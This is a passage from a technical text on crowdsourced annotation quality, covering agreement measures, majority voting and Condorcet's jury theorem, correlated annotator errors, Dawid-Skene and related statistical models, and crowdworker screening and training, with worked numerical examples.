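The rating step of the second format had the lowest agreement of all, which surprised Jurgens. This was probably because the first step had removed the senses that obviously didn't apply. Nearly everyone would have rated those senses 1, and without them only the doubtful senses were left to rate.

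Jurgens also checked whether a different crowd would give the same result, by repeatedly splitting the answers into two random halves and combining each half separately. The two halves agreed at an alpha of 0.815 for best-and-worst choices and 0.409 for the scale, against a usual threshold of 0.8 for good data. The best-and-worst labels are therefore stable, but the evidence that they are right is weaker. On six of the seven words, these labels agreed with the three annotators' ratings better than the annotators agreed among themselves, but the annotators are a weak standard, since their own agreement on "win" was 0.072, hardly better than chance.

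The better format needed at least 21 judgments per sentence for a word with seven senses, compared with ten on the scale. Jurgens also put a simple vocabulary question before each task and rejected the 20 to 30% of submissions in which workers failed it or left too many ratings blank.

### Agreement on the posts where the crowd agreed

*Why They Link* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2026) is a recent comparison of this kind. Five crowdworkers, who had all passed a screening test, read 1,000 Twitter posts and judged why each author had included a link. They chose among six purposes, such as sharing information, promoting something or supporting an argument. The labelling cost about 750 dollars, or 15 cents a label, more than a hundred times what Snow and colleagues paid.

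The five workers did not agree much with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.216. But Lan and colleagues also labelled some of the posts themselves, as experts, and Cohen's kappa between their labels and the crowd's was 0.793, which they call substantial agreement.

The high figure covers only the 775 of 1,000 posts with high consensus, which the paper defines as at least four of the five workers choosing the same purpose. Its percentages suggest that agreement among three may have been enough, because it describes the same 22.5% of posts as lacking high consensus in one place and as lacking any majority in another.

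Either way, the selection raises the figure. Workers tend to agree on a post when its purpose is obvious, and the authors will usually see that purpose too. The comparison left out the posts that split the workers, where the authors would have been most likely to disagree with the crowd.

As a hypothetical example of the size of the effect, suppose the crowd's most popular label matches Lan and colleagues' label on 87% of the 775 clear posts but only 40% of the other 225, which makes 76% over all 1,000. If chance agreement is 35% in both cases, kappa is 0.80 on the clear posts and 0.64 on the full set. The real drop could be larger or smaller, and Lan and colleagues could have measured it by labelling the other 225 posts. A kappa of 0.793 is still useful to someone who plans to keep only the labels on which workers agree, but it doesn't measure how well the crowd labels a typical post.

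The choice of experts may also have helped. The categories came from purposes that crowdworkers had described in their own words and sorted into groups. The authors then refined the names and definitions with the help of an AI model. Workers were thus using categories close to their own way of thinking, and the experts had settled the definitions themselves.

Lan and colleagues also looked at why workers had split on some posts. Many were replies that the workers had seen without the rest of the conversation. When the same five workers saw the earlier posts for 83 of these unclear replies, they reached a majority on 80% of them, and five new workers reached one on 78%. Lan and colleagues conclude that context makes the labels more accurate. But they did not compare the new majorities with labels of their own, so the workers may only have agreed more.

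## Why voting helps and when it stops helping

In Kapelner and colleagues' test of word meanings, the most popular answer among ten workers was right more often than a single worker's answer. Probability theory explains such gains, and also why some crowds stop improving after a few workers and others get worse.

### The accuracy of a majority

Suppose three workers each label an item yes or no, each is right with probability 0.7, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three workers are right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of these cases has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, so the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.147 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

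For any odd number *n* of workers who are each right with probability *p*, the same reasoning gives a sum over every number *k* of right votes that makes a majority:

accuracy = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* workers are right. The table shows the result for three values of *p*.

| Workers per item | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
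|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Condorcet published this result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a biased coin. As votes accumulate, the share of right votes settles close to *p*. If *p* is 0.7, that share ends up above half, so the majority is almost always right. If *p* is 0.4, it ends up below half, so the majority is almost always wrong.

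*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) applied the sum to low-cost labelling. Extra workers help most when each is moderately accurate. At an accuracy of 0.7, going from one worker to three adds about eight percentage points, but at 0.9, going from three to eleven adds less than three. Adding a sixth worker to five does not help, as Snow and colleagues noted, because the extra vote can only turn some majorities into ties. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best worker alone. Three workers with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 reach 0.788 together, slightly below the best worker's 0.8, unless the vote gives better workers more weight.

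When there are more than two possible labels, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even if it gets less than half. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that if workers are on average better than random guessing, the vote of a large enough crowd will almost certainly label every item correctly. For a word with nine senses, an accuracy just above 11% would be enough. But this can only hold if the wrong answers are spread evenly. If 40% of workers pick the right sense and 45% pick the same wrong one, a larger crowd makes the wrong sense more likely to win.

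### Random and shared errors

Voting reliably helps if each worker is more likely to be right than wrong on every item and workers' errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. High average accuracy does not guarantee the first condition, because most workers may still be wrong on some items.

Voting usually corrects random errors, such as when a worker skims a sentence or clicks the wrong button, because other workers will probably not make the same error on the same item. But voting can confirm an error that workers share. For example, when a surgeon writes that a patient's lymph nodes were "positive", meaning that they contained cancer, readers without medical training may take this for good news. If most of them do, the majority label will be wrong.

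Workers can make the same errors without communicating. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors who see the same evidence do not judge independently, because misleading evidence misleads them all. Similarly, annotators read the same sentence and instructions, and an ambiguity in either can push them all towards the same wrong label. Dust on a camera lens misled the eye doctors in Krause and colleagues' study in the same way. Workers who pass their tasks to the same AI model share an even stronger influence, and ten such votes could be worth little more than one.

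### A crowd that gets worse as it grows

In an invented dataset, 80% of items need only ordinary reading, and workers label each of them correctly with probability 0.9. The other 20% need special knowledge, and workers label each of these correctly with probability 0.3, because the untrained reading usually points to the wrong label. The last column shows the accuracy expected if all items were equally hard and workers had the same average accuracy of 0.78.

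| Workers per item | Ordinary items | Special-knowledge items | All items | Expected from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 | 0.926 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.078 | 0.815 | 0.981 |
| An endless crowd | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

Majority voting is more accurate with five workers than with one, but less accurate with eleven than with five. Five votes are enough to correct nearly all the mistakes on ordinary items. Beyond that, adding workers mainly makes the majority wrong more often on difficult items, where most workers choose the wrong answer. As the number of workers grows without limit, the majority gets every ordinary item right and every difficult one wrong, so its accuracy approaches the share of ordinary items.

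Adding one specialist to the crowd barely helps. If one of the five workers were a specialist who is right on 95% of the difficult items, the majority would still be right on only 34% of them, because the specialist would usually need at least two of the other four to agree. The majority vote in Krause and colleagues' study lost observations in the same way.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give a similar example about economic advisers. Each adviser is right with probability 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.49 on the other half. One adviser is right 74% of the time, while a very large group is right only 50% of the time. But at 0.49 it takes thousands of votes for the majority to become reliably wrong. With ten workers, the majority vote on such items is close to a coin toss, so voting noticeably lowers accuracy only on items where most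 workers clearly prefer the wrong label.

They also prove when a larger group is at least as accurate as a smaller one on average. Across all questions, accuracy must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The invented dataset fails this condition because workers have an accuracy of 0.3 on a fifth of the items and 0.7 on none. If their accuracy on the difficult items were 0.1 instead, the dataset would meet the condition, since 0.9 is more common than 0.1. The crowd's accuracy would then rise from 0.74 with one worker towards 0.80 without ever falling. Voting would no longer reduce accuracy, even though the workers know less, because a single worker would have few right answers on the difficult items for the vote to remove.

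### How many independent raters a group is worth

For numerical ratings, researchers usually take the average instead of a majority. If each rater's errors have variance *v* and are independent, the error of the average of *n* raters has variance v/n, which shrinks towards zero. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Asking how many independent raters would have given the same variance leads to the effective number:

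effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 3.6 independent raters. As more such raters are added, the equivalent number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so it never exceeds five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called limits of this kind "remarkably low".

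The formula resembles the one for the reliability of averaged ratings, applied earlier to Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. In the reliability formula, though, *r* is a single rater's reliability, so a high value is good. That formula also assumes that the psychiatrists' errors are unrelated, so any error they shared would count as agreement and make the average look more reliable than it is.

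Like any measure based on correlation, the effective number does not detect a bias that is the same on every item. If a thousand workers all rated every item ten points too high, their average would be very stable but ten points too high.

Recent measurements of correlated errors come mostly from AI models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged textual entailment on 1,000 sentence pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% if the judges had voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

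Kohli reports higher effective numbers for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets. But the reference label for each item was the majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. These figures therefore can't show how often lay people make the same mistakes on questions that need an expert.

Better judges may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared AI models that judged which of two AI answers was better. Five smaller models, each used with two sets of instructions, averaged about 63% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.2. Three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time on the same 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The paper did not establish the cause. If careful human workers behave the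 same way, picking better workers would remove many random errors and leave the shared ones.

The effective number describes an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In the invented dataset, two workers' errors have a correlation of 0.34 across all items, which gives an unlimited crowd an effective number of about three independent workers. A majority vote of three independent workers, each with an accuracy of 0.78, would reach 0.88, but the unlimited crowd reaches only 0.80. The effective number does not show that the shared errors are concentrated on a fifth of the items, where they decide the vote.

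### How to tell which kind of error a crowd makes

On this account, crowds should match experts on tasks where lay people's mistakes are mostly random. They should fail, whatever their size, on tasks where most lay people make the same mistake. Between these cases, where lay people merely guess, a crowd's vote on a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time, however many people vote.

A researcher can check whether extra votes help on a particular dataset by plotting accuracy against the number of workers, as Snow and colleagues did for whole tasks, but with separate curves for easy and hard items. This requires good reference labels for a sample of items and perhaps eleven crowd labels for each. For every crowd size from one to eleven, the researcher draws many random groups of workers, takes each group's majority vote and averages the accuracy. A single curve for the invented dataset would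 rise from 0.78 to 0.83 and then flatten, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. Separate curves would show accuracy rising to 1.00 on the easy items and falling from 0.30 to 0.08 on the hard ones.

The result depends on how the researcher decides which items are hard. Disagreement among workers is a poor guide, since workers agree on items where nearly all of them make the same mistake. Sorting items by whether the crowd got them right is also misleading. Suppose all errors are random and every worker is right 60% of the time on every item. With ten workers per item, fewer than half will be right on about 17% of items by chance. A curve drawn for those items from the same votes would fall, and the researcher would wrongly infer shared error. It is safer to have an expert mark the items that need special knowledge before anyone looks at the votes. Alternatively, the researcher can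 sort the items using half of the workers and draw the curves from the other half.

If nobody can sort the items, the researcher can count how many workers were right on each. With ten workers per item, three or fewer would be right on 13% of items in the invented dataset, compared with about 0.2% if every item had the average accuracy of 0.78. Kohli found the same pattern among the AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

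Wrong reference labels, like the one for the Egyptian president, can also make the curve fall, because a larger crowd will agree on the true label more often and be marked wrong. The votes alone cannot show whether the cause is the reference labels or errors that annotators share, so an expert has to recheck the disputed labels.

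## Statistical models of annotator error

A majority vote counts every worker equally, even when some are much more accurate than others. A researcher who knows each worker's accuracy can do better by giving the accurate ones more weight. If workers make mistakes independently and both labels are equally common, the best weight is the logarithm of a worker's odds of being right:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

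A worker who is right with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. A worker at 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. Suppose the worker at 0.9 says yes and two workers at 0.6 say no. Yes has a total weight of 2.20 and no has 0.81, so the weighted vote is yes. The odds that yes is right are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. It would take six workers at 0.6 to outvote the one at 0.9.

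A worker who is right 50% of the time is doing no better than guessing and has a weight of zero. A worker who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, so a yes from that worker counts as evidence for no.

For their entailment and event-order tasks, Snow and colleagues used items with expert labels to estimate how often each worker gave each answer when the right answer was yes and when it was no. If a worker says yes to 95% of the true entailments but also to 60% of the false ones, a yes from that worker is weak evidence, with a weight of log(0.95 / 0.60) = 0.46. A no is stronger evidence, with a weight of log(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08, because the worker rarely says no to a true entailment.

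These weights produced the four-point gain on entailment, averaged over crowds of two to ten workers, and a 3.4-point gain on event order. A similar correction for the emotion ratings, which adjusted for workers who rated too high or too erratically, raised the correlation with the experts by only 0.6%.

Snow and colleagues describe the method as needing a small amount of expert-labelled data, but in their test 95% of the items supplied reference labels. They split the items into 20 parts and labelled each part with weights learned from the other 19. The gain would probably be smaller with fewer reference labels. Many workers on the entailment task labelled only 20 items, so if experts had labelled a tenth of the dataset, such a worker would have answered about two items with known answers.

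### Estimating error rates without the answers

Annotator weights can be estimated without reference labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows which is right.

Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix. This is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the annotator might give, and each cell holds the probability of giving that label when the row's label is true. The model also has a prevalence for each label, which is the share of items for which it is the right one. It assumes that, once the true label is fixed, annotators make their mistakes independently. The probability that label *k* is right for an item is then proportional to

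prevalence of k × (for each annotator, the probability of the label they gave if k is true)

with all the annotators' probabilities multiplied together.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two labels, where label 1 is right for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. For one item, two annotators choose label 1 and one chooses label 2.

| Label given | Probability if label 1 is true | Probability if label 2 is true |
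|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For label 1 the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for label 2 it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Label 2 therefore has a probability of 0.89, although most annotators chose label 1.

The same calculation cancels out a worker who answers without reading. If someone picks label 1 for 90% of items regardless of the correct label, each of those answers multiplies both products by 0.9, which doesn't change the result. A worker with a consistent bias can still be informative. For example, when one of Passonneau and Carpenter's workers chose the first dictionary sense of "help", the right sense was often the sixth.

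The difficulty is that one needs error rates to estimate the labels and labels to estimate the error rates. Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, which alternates between the two:

1. Start with the votes as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the current guess to estimate the confusion matrices and the prevalences.
3. Use these to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
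4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, an item with a 0.8 probability of yes counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", never fits the votes worse after a round than before it, but it can settle on a solution that is better only than nearby ones.

### Three workers and nine notes

Suppose workers A, B and C read nine hospital notes and mark whether each one records a bad reaction to a drug. All three agree on four notes. B's answer differs from the other workers' on two notes, C's on two others and A's on the last one. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each worker has a single accuracy instead of a full confusion matrix, and that yes and no are equally common.

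The majority label matches A's on eight of the nine notes and B's and C's on seven each, so the first accuracy estimates are 8/9 for A and 7/9 for B and C. On the note where A disagrees with both B and C, these estimates still favour the label B and C gave, but with a probability of only 0.605. The next round therefore counts that note as 0.605 of a correct label for each of them, instead of a full one.

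| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C | Probability that A is right on the disputed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.729 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.882 | 0.714 | 0.546 |
| 7 | 0.903 | 0.701 | 0.630 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |

By the third round the model favours A's label over the majority's, and after many more rounds it estimates that A is always right. These final estimates fit the votes exactly. If two workers are each wrong on a third of the notes, independently, they will both be wrong on one note in nine on average, so chance alone can explain why B and C once agreed against A.

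Nine notes are too few to show that anyone is always right. With so little data, the best-fitting estimates can be very overconfident.

### Adding a classifier, item difficulty and spammers

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) trains a program while estimating the labels. The researchers were building programs to tell cancerous from benign spots on medical images, where only a biopsy gives the true answer and radiologists often disagree. The program's prediction for an image, based on features such as the spot's shape, replaces the overall prevalence in the formula. The program learns from the current label probabilities, its predictions help to revise them, and the cycle repeats.

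Raykar and colleagues tested the joint method on 2,115 spots from mammograms with known biopsy results, using simulated radiologists, two of them accurate and three little better than guessing. The area under the curve, which Krause and colleagues also used for eye photographs, was 0.913 with the joint method, 0.882 when the program learned from majority votes and 0.915 when it learned from the biopsies. But the simulated radiologists made independent mistakes, as the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the area was 0.879 with the joint method, 0.828 with majority votes and 0.909 with biopsies, so the joint method recovered more than half of what majority voting had lost. They concede in a footnote that real radiologists' labels are correlated, since nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

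Other models add item difficulty, so that a mistake on a hard item lowers a worker's estimated ability less. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a 2013 model designed to find spammers, assumes that a worker either gives the true label or ignores the item and picks a label out of habit. Each worker has a credibility, which is how often they do not label out of habit, and a set of preferred labels for when they do.

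In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models on Snow and colleagues' three multiple-choice tasks and on data from Phrase Detectives, an online game. Its players decide, among other things, whether a phrase refers to something new or something already mentioned in the text. On the word sense and event order tasks, the models did about as well as majority voting. The table shows their accuracy on the other two datasets.

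| Method | Entailment | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Same error rates for all workers | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.89 | – |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dawid and Skene, with workers drawn towards the average | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Worker ability and item difficulty | 0.93 | – |

The gain comes from modelling differences between workers. Modelling item difficulty added nothing on entailment, and the game data had too few labels per item to estimate it. The gain was larger in the game, where a few good players had made most of the labels and many much weaker players had made the rest. The variant that pulls the estimates for individual workers towards the average is meant for people who have labelled only a few items. Paun and colleagues suggest that it did poorly in the game because the average of two such different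 groups does not describe either one.

The game also had seven players who confessed to spamming. MACE estimated that one of them had a credibility of zero and a 99% preference for the answer "new". Like the worker who marked every hospital note negative, such players can look accurate, because typically more than 60% of phrases really are new. Half of the confessed spammers scored 55% or better.

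### Forty-five words and a certainty for each label

To argue for these models, Passonneau and Carpenter took 45 words from a project in which trained undergraduates had chosen WordNet senses for about 1,000 sentences per word, usually with one student per sentence. They then had up to 25 crowdworkers label each sentence and estimated the right senses with Dawid and Skene's model.

The students' labels had cost about $0.70 per sentence, while the crowd's cost $0.33 per sentence for all workers combined. These were not typical crowdworkers, since the task admitted only people who had completed 20,000 earlier tasks with a 98% approval rate, and its title appealed to "American English Word Mavens".

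The model also gives each label a probability, which a single student's label does not have. For 42 of the 45 words, the chosen sense had a probability above 0.99 in about 80% or more of the sentences. The students had agreed poorly on many of these words, with an alpha below 0.5 on 20 of them. Someone training a program on the data can drop the uncertain labels or give them less weight. In Paun and colleagues' tests, dropping the least certain labels raised the accuracy of every model.

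Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that the crowd's labels are at least as good as the students', because a crowdworker's label carried about as much information as a student's on the four words they examined, so combining many workers' labels should give a better label than one student's. But on about half of the words, the model's labels often differed from the students', and the study had no separate set of reference labels to show which were right. Some of these disagreements probably came from the dictionary, WordNet. For "meet", the students chose "fill or meet a want or need" in 19% of cases where the crowd preferred "satisfy a condition or restriction", and a later version of WordNet dropped the crowd's sense.

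The probability of 0.99 is also reliable only if workers make mistakes independently. If the errors of 25 workers had a correlation of 0.2, their labels would provide about as much information as those of four independent workers, and the model's estimate would be far too certain. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that correlated answers call for wider margins of error. They left item difficulty out to keep the model simple.

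### When the one who disagrees is right

Without reference labels, a model estimates a worker's accuracy entirely from how well their answers agree with other workers' answers. This works reasonably well when mistakes are random, but when most workers make the same mistake, the model labels it as correct and lowers its accuracy estimate for anyone who avoided it.

Suppose A is a nurse and B and C have no medical training. All three read the same 20 notes, and A labels every note correctly. B and C misread the same four notes, and each also misreads one note that the other gets right. The true accuracies are 1.00 for A and 0.75 for B and C. The simple model from the nine-note example, fitted to these votes, estimates their accuracies as 0.78 for A and 0.95 for B and C. On each of the four notes that only A labelled correctly, it gives a probability of 0.99 that A is wrong. A majority vote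 would get the same four notes wrong, but it would not assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong labels.

With three workers, one can see exactly how this happens. For any pair, let *g* be twice their rate of agreement minus one, so that *g* is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. If their mistakes are independent and their accuracies are *a* and *b*, then g = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1). Combining the three pairs gives A's accuracy:

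(2a − 1)² = g(A,B) × g(A,C) / g(B,C)

The nurse (A) agrees with each of the others on 15 of the 20 notes, so both values of *g* in the numerator are 0.5. B and C agree on 18, so the value in the denominator is 0.8. The fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.3125, which makes *a* 0.78. Because the agreement between B and C is in the denominator, A's estimated accuracy falls when B and C agree more, even if they agree by making the same mistakes.

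Checking how well the model fits the votes doesn't help, because it fits the 20 notes perfectly, as it did the nine. It has three accuracies to adjust and only three independent agreement rates to match. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the exact solution for three medical tests and states that the estimates have no basis if the tests' errors are not independent.

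Medical statisticians have tried to fix this by building the dependence into the model, because they face the same problem when several imperfect tests disagree about a patient and nobody can check the diagnosis. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a model that describes the dependence wrongly can give biased estimates of the tests' error rates and of how common the disease is. They also found that, with a small number of tests, the usual statistical comparisons may not show which description is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, says this difficulty arises with ten or fewer tests. Passonneau and Carpenter's 25 labels per sentence exceed that number, but many crowd datasets have ten or fewer labels per item.

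### How expert labels help

Even when all mistakes are independent, votes alone can't show which label is which. In the nine-note example, the votes fit equally well if A is always wrong and B and C are each wrong on two thirds of the notes. Starting from the majority vote leads the algorithm to the more plausible solution, because it effectively assumes that most workers are usually right. Paun and colleagues, whose method did not start from the votes, used a small sample of reference labels, such as five items per category, to choose between solutions that fit equally well.

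Modelling shared errors takes more expert labels than that, though perhaps not many more. Albert and Dodd later studied cases where researchers know the true diagnosis for some of the patients. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, knowing it for even a small percentage of patients made the estimated error rates insensitive to how the model described the dependence between tests.

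The number of expert labels needed depends on how often the errors occur and whether the checked items include them. In the example with the nurse, if an expert labels one of the four disputed notes and the algorithm keeps that label fixed, the model still gives B and C a probability of about 0.92 of being right on the other three. If the expert labels two, the probability for the remaining two is close to 0.5. The model gives the nurse's label a clearly higher probability on the last note only if the expert has labelled the other three. The example has only 20 notes, but it shows that a few corrections may not outweigh the agreement on everything else.

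Expert labels also don't make workers' mistakes independent. Suppose a researcher knows that a specialist is right 99% of the time and lay workers 75% of the time, which gives odds of 99 to 1 for the specialist and 3 to 1 for each lay worker. If the model treats errors as independent, five lay workers who agree have combined odds of 243 to 1 and outvote the specialist, even though every weight is correct. If all five have misread the same word, their votes should count for little more than one.

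A partial remedy is to have an expert mark which items need special knowledge and to estimate each worker's accuracy separately on those items. On yes-or-no questions, lay workers who are right on only 30% of them would then get negative weights, so their agreement on an answer would count against it. Once the expert has marked the items, though, it may be simpler to send them to a specialist.

Experts should also check some items on which all the workers agree. In the example, the four notes were disputed only because the nurse disagreed, and a third lay worker might have misread them too.

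## Qualification tests, instructions and training for crowdworkers

Annotator models correct labels after workers have given them, but a requester can also act earlier by choosing who does the task and teaching them how. On Mechanical Turk, a worker could face, in roughly this order, a filter on their record, a test, guidelines with examples, practice with feedback, hidden questions with known answers, bonuses and removal. Most of these controls reduce careless mistakes. Mistakes that most workers make for the same reason are harder to prevent, and the requester usually has to know about them first.

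### Filters and entry tests

The approval filter costs nothing, but it is weak. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) sought workers to judge short summaries of articles, and admitted only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Of 200 such people, 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and pick particular answers. Automatic approval probably helped careless workers keep such good records. The filter also shuts out careful newcomers.

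The attention check was part of a longer test. Workers read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as whether everything in a summary also appears in the article. They then answered yes or no for each quality on three summaries, and Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with their own. Only 26 of the 200 workers passed the attention check and made at most one mistake. Another 112 passed the attention check but made two or more mistakes.

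In the second stage, workers rated how well 40 summaries captured the main points of their articles, which was about an hour of work. Nineteen of the 26 accepted the task and 12 finished it. Everyone who finished passed, so the stage tested only stamina. One of the 12 submitted most of the ratings in less time than Zhang and colleagues thought necessary to read the articles.

The 12 remaining workers then did a different task, scoring how much information a summary shared with a reference summary. Eight completed it, and their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who had passed only the approval filter. Removing unreliable workers from the 276 afterwards, using the spammer-detection model MACE, raised that group's alpha to 0.380.

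High agreement did not mean that the workers were right. Zhang and colleagues compared workers' scores on 50 of these items with experts' scores. The rank correlation was 0.03 for the selected workers and 0.08 for workers from a pool that CloudResearch had vetted. The 95% interval for the selected workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so their true correlation with the experts could be strongly negative or fairly high. The experts' own alpha was 0.52, close to the workers', so both groups were moderately consistent. The workers may have shared a reading of the scale that the experts didn't hold. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) promised "high-quality annotations" in the preprint's abstract, but the published abstract has "high-agreement annotations".

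Short tests mainly catch people who guess. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, gave 200 workers five reading questions with five options each and admitted the 60% who got at least three right. Someone picking at random would pass this test 6% of the time. Workers who answer 90% of questions correctly would pass 99% of the time, and those who answer only 70% correctly would pass 84% of the time. Separating these two groups of workers takes a longer test or a higher pass mark, but a higher pass mark also rejects more good workers by chance.

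Requesters set very different pass marks for qualification tests. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) required workers who labelled how pieces of text connect to get only half of a practice text right. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected preferences between AI answers, required annotators to match the research team's answer key on at least 90% of items. A strict key works well when questions have one right answer, but on questions of value it selects people who share the team's opinions, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other people think.

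Asking people about themselves is less reliable than testing them. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe Mechanical Turk workers who misstated their characteristics to get into paid studies. They recommend asking about a trait when nothing depends on the answer, then inviting only the people who fit to a second study. A project that wants nurses, for example, could ask all workers their occupation in a first survey and later invite only the nurses to label.

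### Guidelines and practice with feedback

Written guidelines can remove an error that workers share if it comes from not knowing a rule. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) asked workers which relations a sentence expressed between a person and a place, such as nationality, place of birth or place of residence. The official guidelines count only what the sentence states directly. If it says that someone works in a city, marking the city as their home is an error, even though they probably live there.

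Liu and colleagues made workers complete an interactive tutorial before they could earn any money. The tutorial explained one or two relations at a time, with practice sentences for each. Workers who made a mistake immediately saw the right answer with an explanation, and had to correct every mistake before going on. They then answered five screening questions, and those who got most of them wrong could not continue.

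An earlier project had already had untrained workers label the same sentences, taking the majority vote of five workers and also using hidden questions. Liu and colleagues compared both sets of labels on 200 random sentences against reference labels that two of them had agreed on.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers, majority of five | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Workers who had done the tutorial | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

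Precision rose much more than recall. That fits the rule about direct statements, because untrained workers who mark plausible guesses will produce many false positives. They will also tend to make the same ones, and collecting five votes had not removed these errors. But Liu and colleagues changed the tutorial, the screening and the choice of hidden questions together, so the experiment can't show how much the tutorial contributed. It probably contributed a good deal, since the earlier project had also screened its workers.

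The tutorial needs sentences that an expert has already labelled. Abad, Nabi and Moschitti (2017), in *Self-Crowdsourcing Training for Relation Extraction*, tried to train workers without them. They had a program label the sentences, used its most confident labels as teaching examples and presented them from easy to hard. On 100 sentences that an expert checked, the workers' labels were 82% correct, compared with 91% for Liu and colleagues' workers and 56% for automatic labels. Expert examples seem to add nine points of accuracy here, although with 100 sentences part of that gap could be chance.

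Unclear guidelines can cause low agreement. For *Re-TACRED* (2021), crowdworkers relabelled a whole dataset of relations under clearer definitions and stricter quality control, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, well above the agreement in the original dataset. If the original definitions were ambiguous, better workers would have helped less than clearer definitions, because even careful people interpret an ambiguous definition differently.

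Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, recruited and trained a small group of workers to record who did what to whom in a sentence by writing questions and answers about each verb. For a sentence in which Perry cuts funding, one question would be "Who cut something?" and the answer "Perry". They first opened the task to the whole crowd and contacted the workers who did reasonably well. Thirty people read a short guide and labelled two practice rounds of 15 verbs each. After each round they received an email listing their errors and omissions. Training took about two paid hours for each worker and about half an hour of a trainer's time per worker. Roit and colleagues kept 11 of the 30.

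They compared the trained workers' labels with labels that untrained workers had made for *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018), using 100 verbs for which three of the researchers had made an expert reference. Precision was almost the same, at 88.0% for the trained workers and 86.4% for the untrained ones, but recall was 95.5% for the trained workers and only 70.5% for the untrained ones. The price per verb was also similar, at 54 cents for trained workers and about 51 cents for untrained ones.

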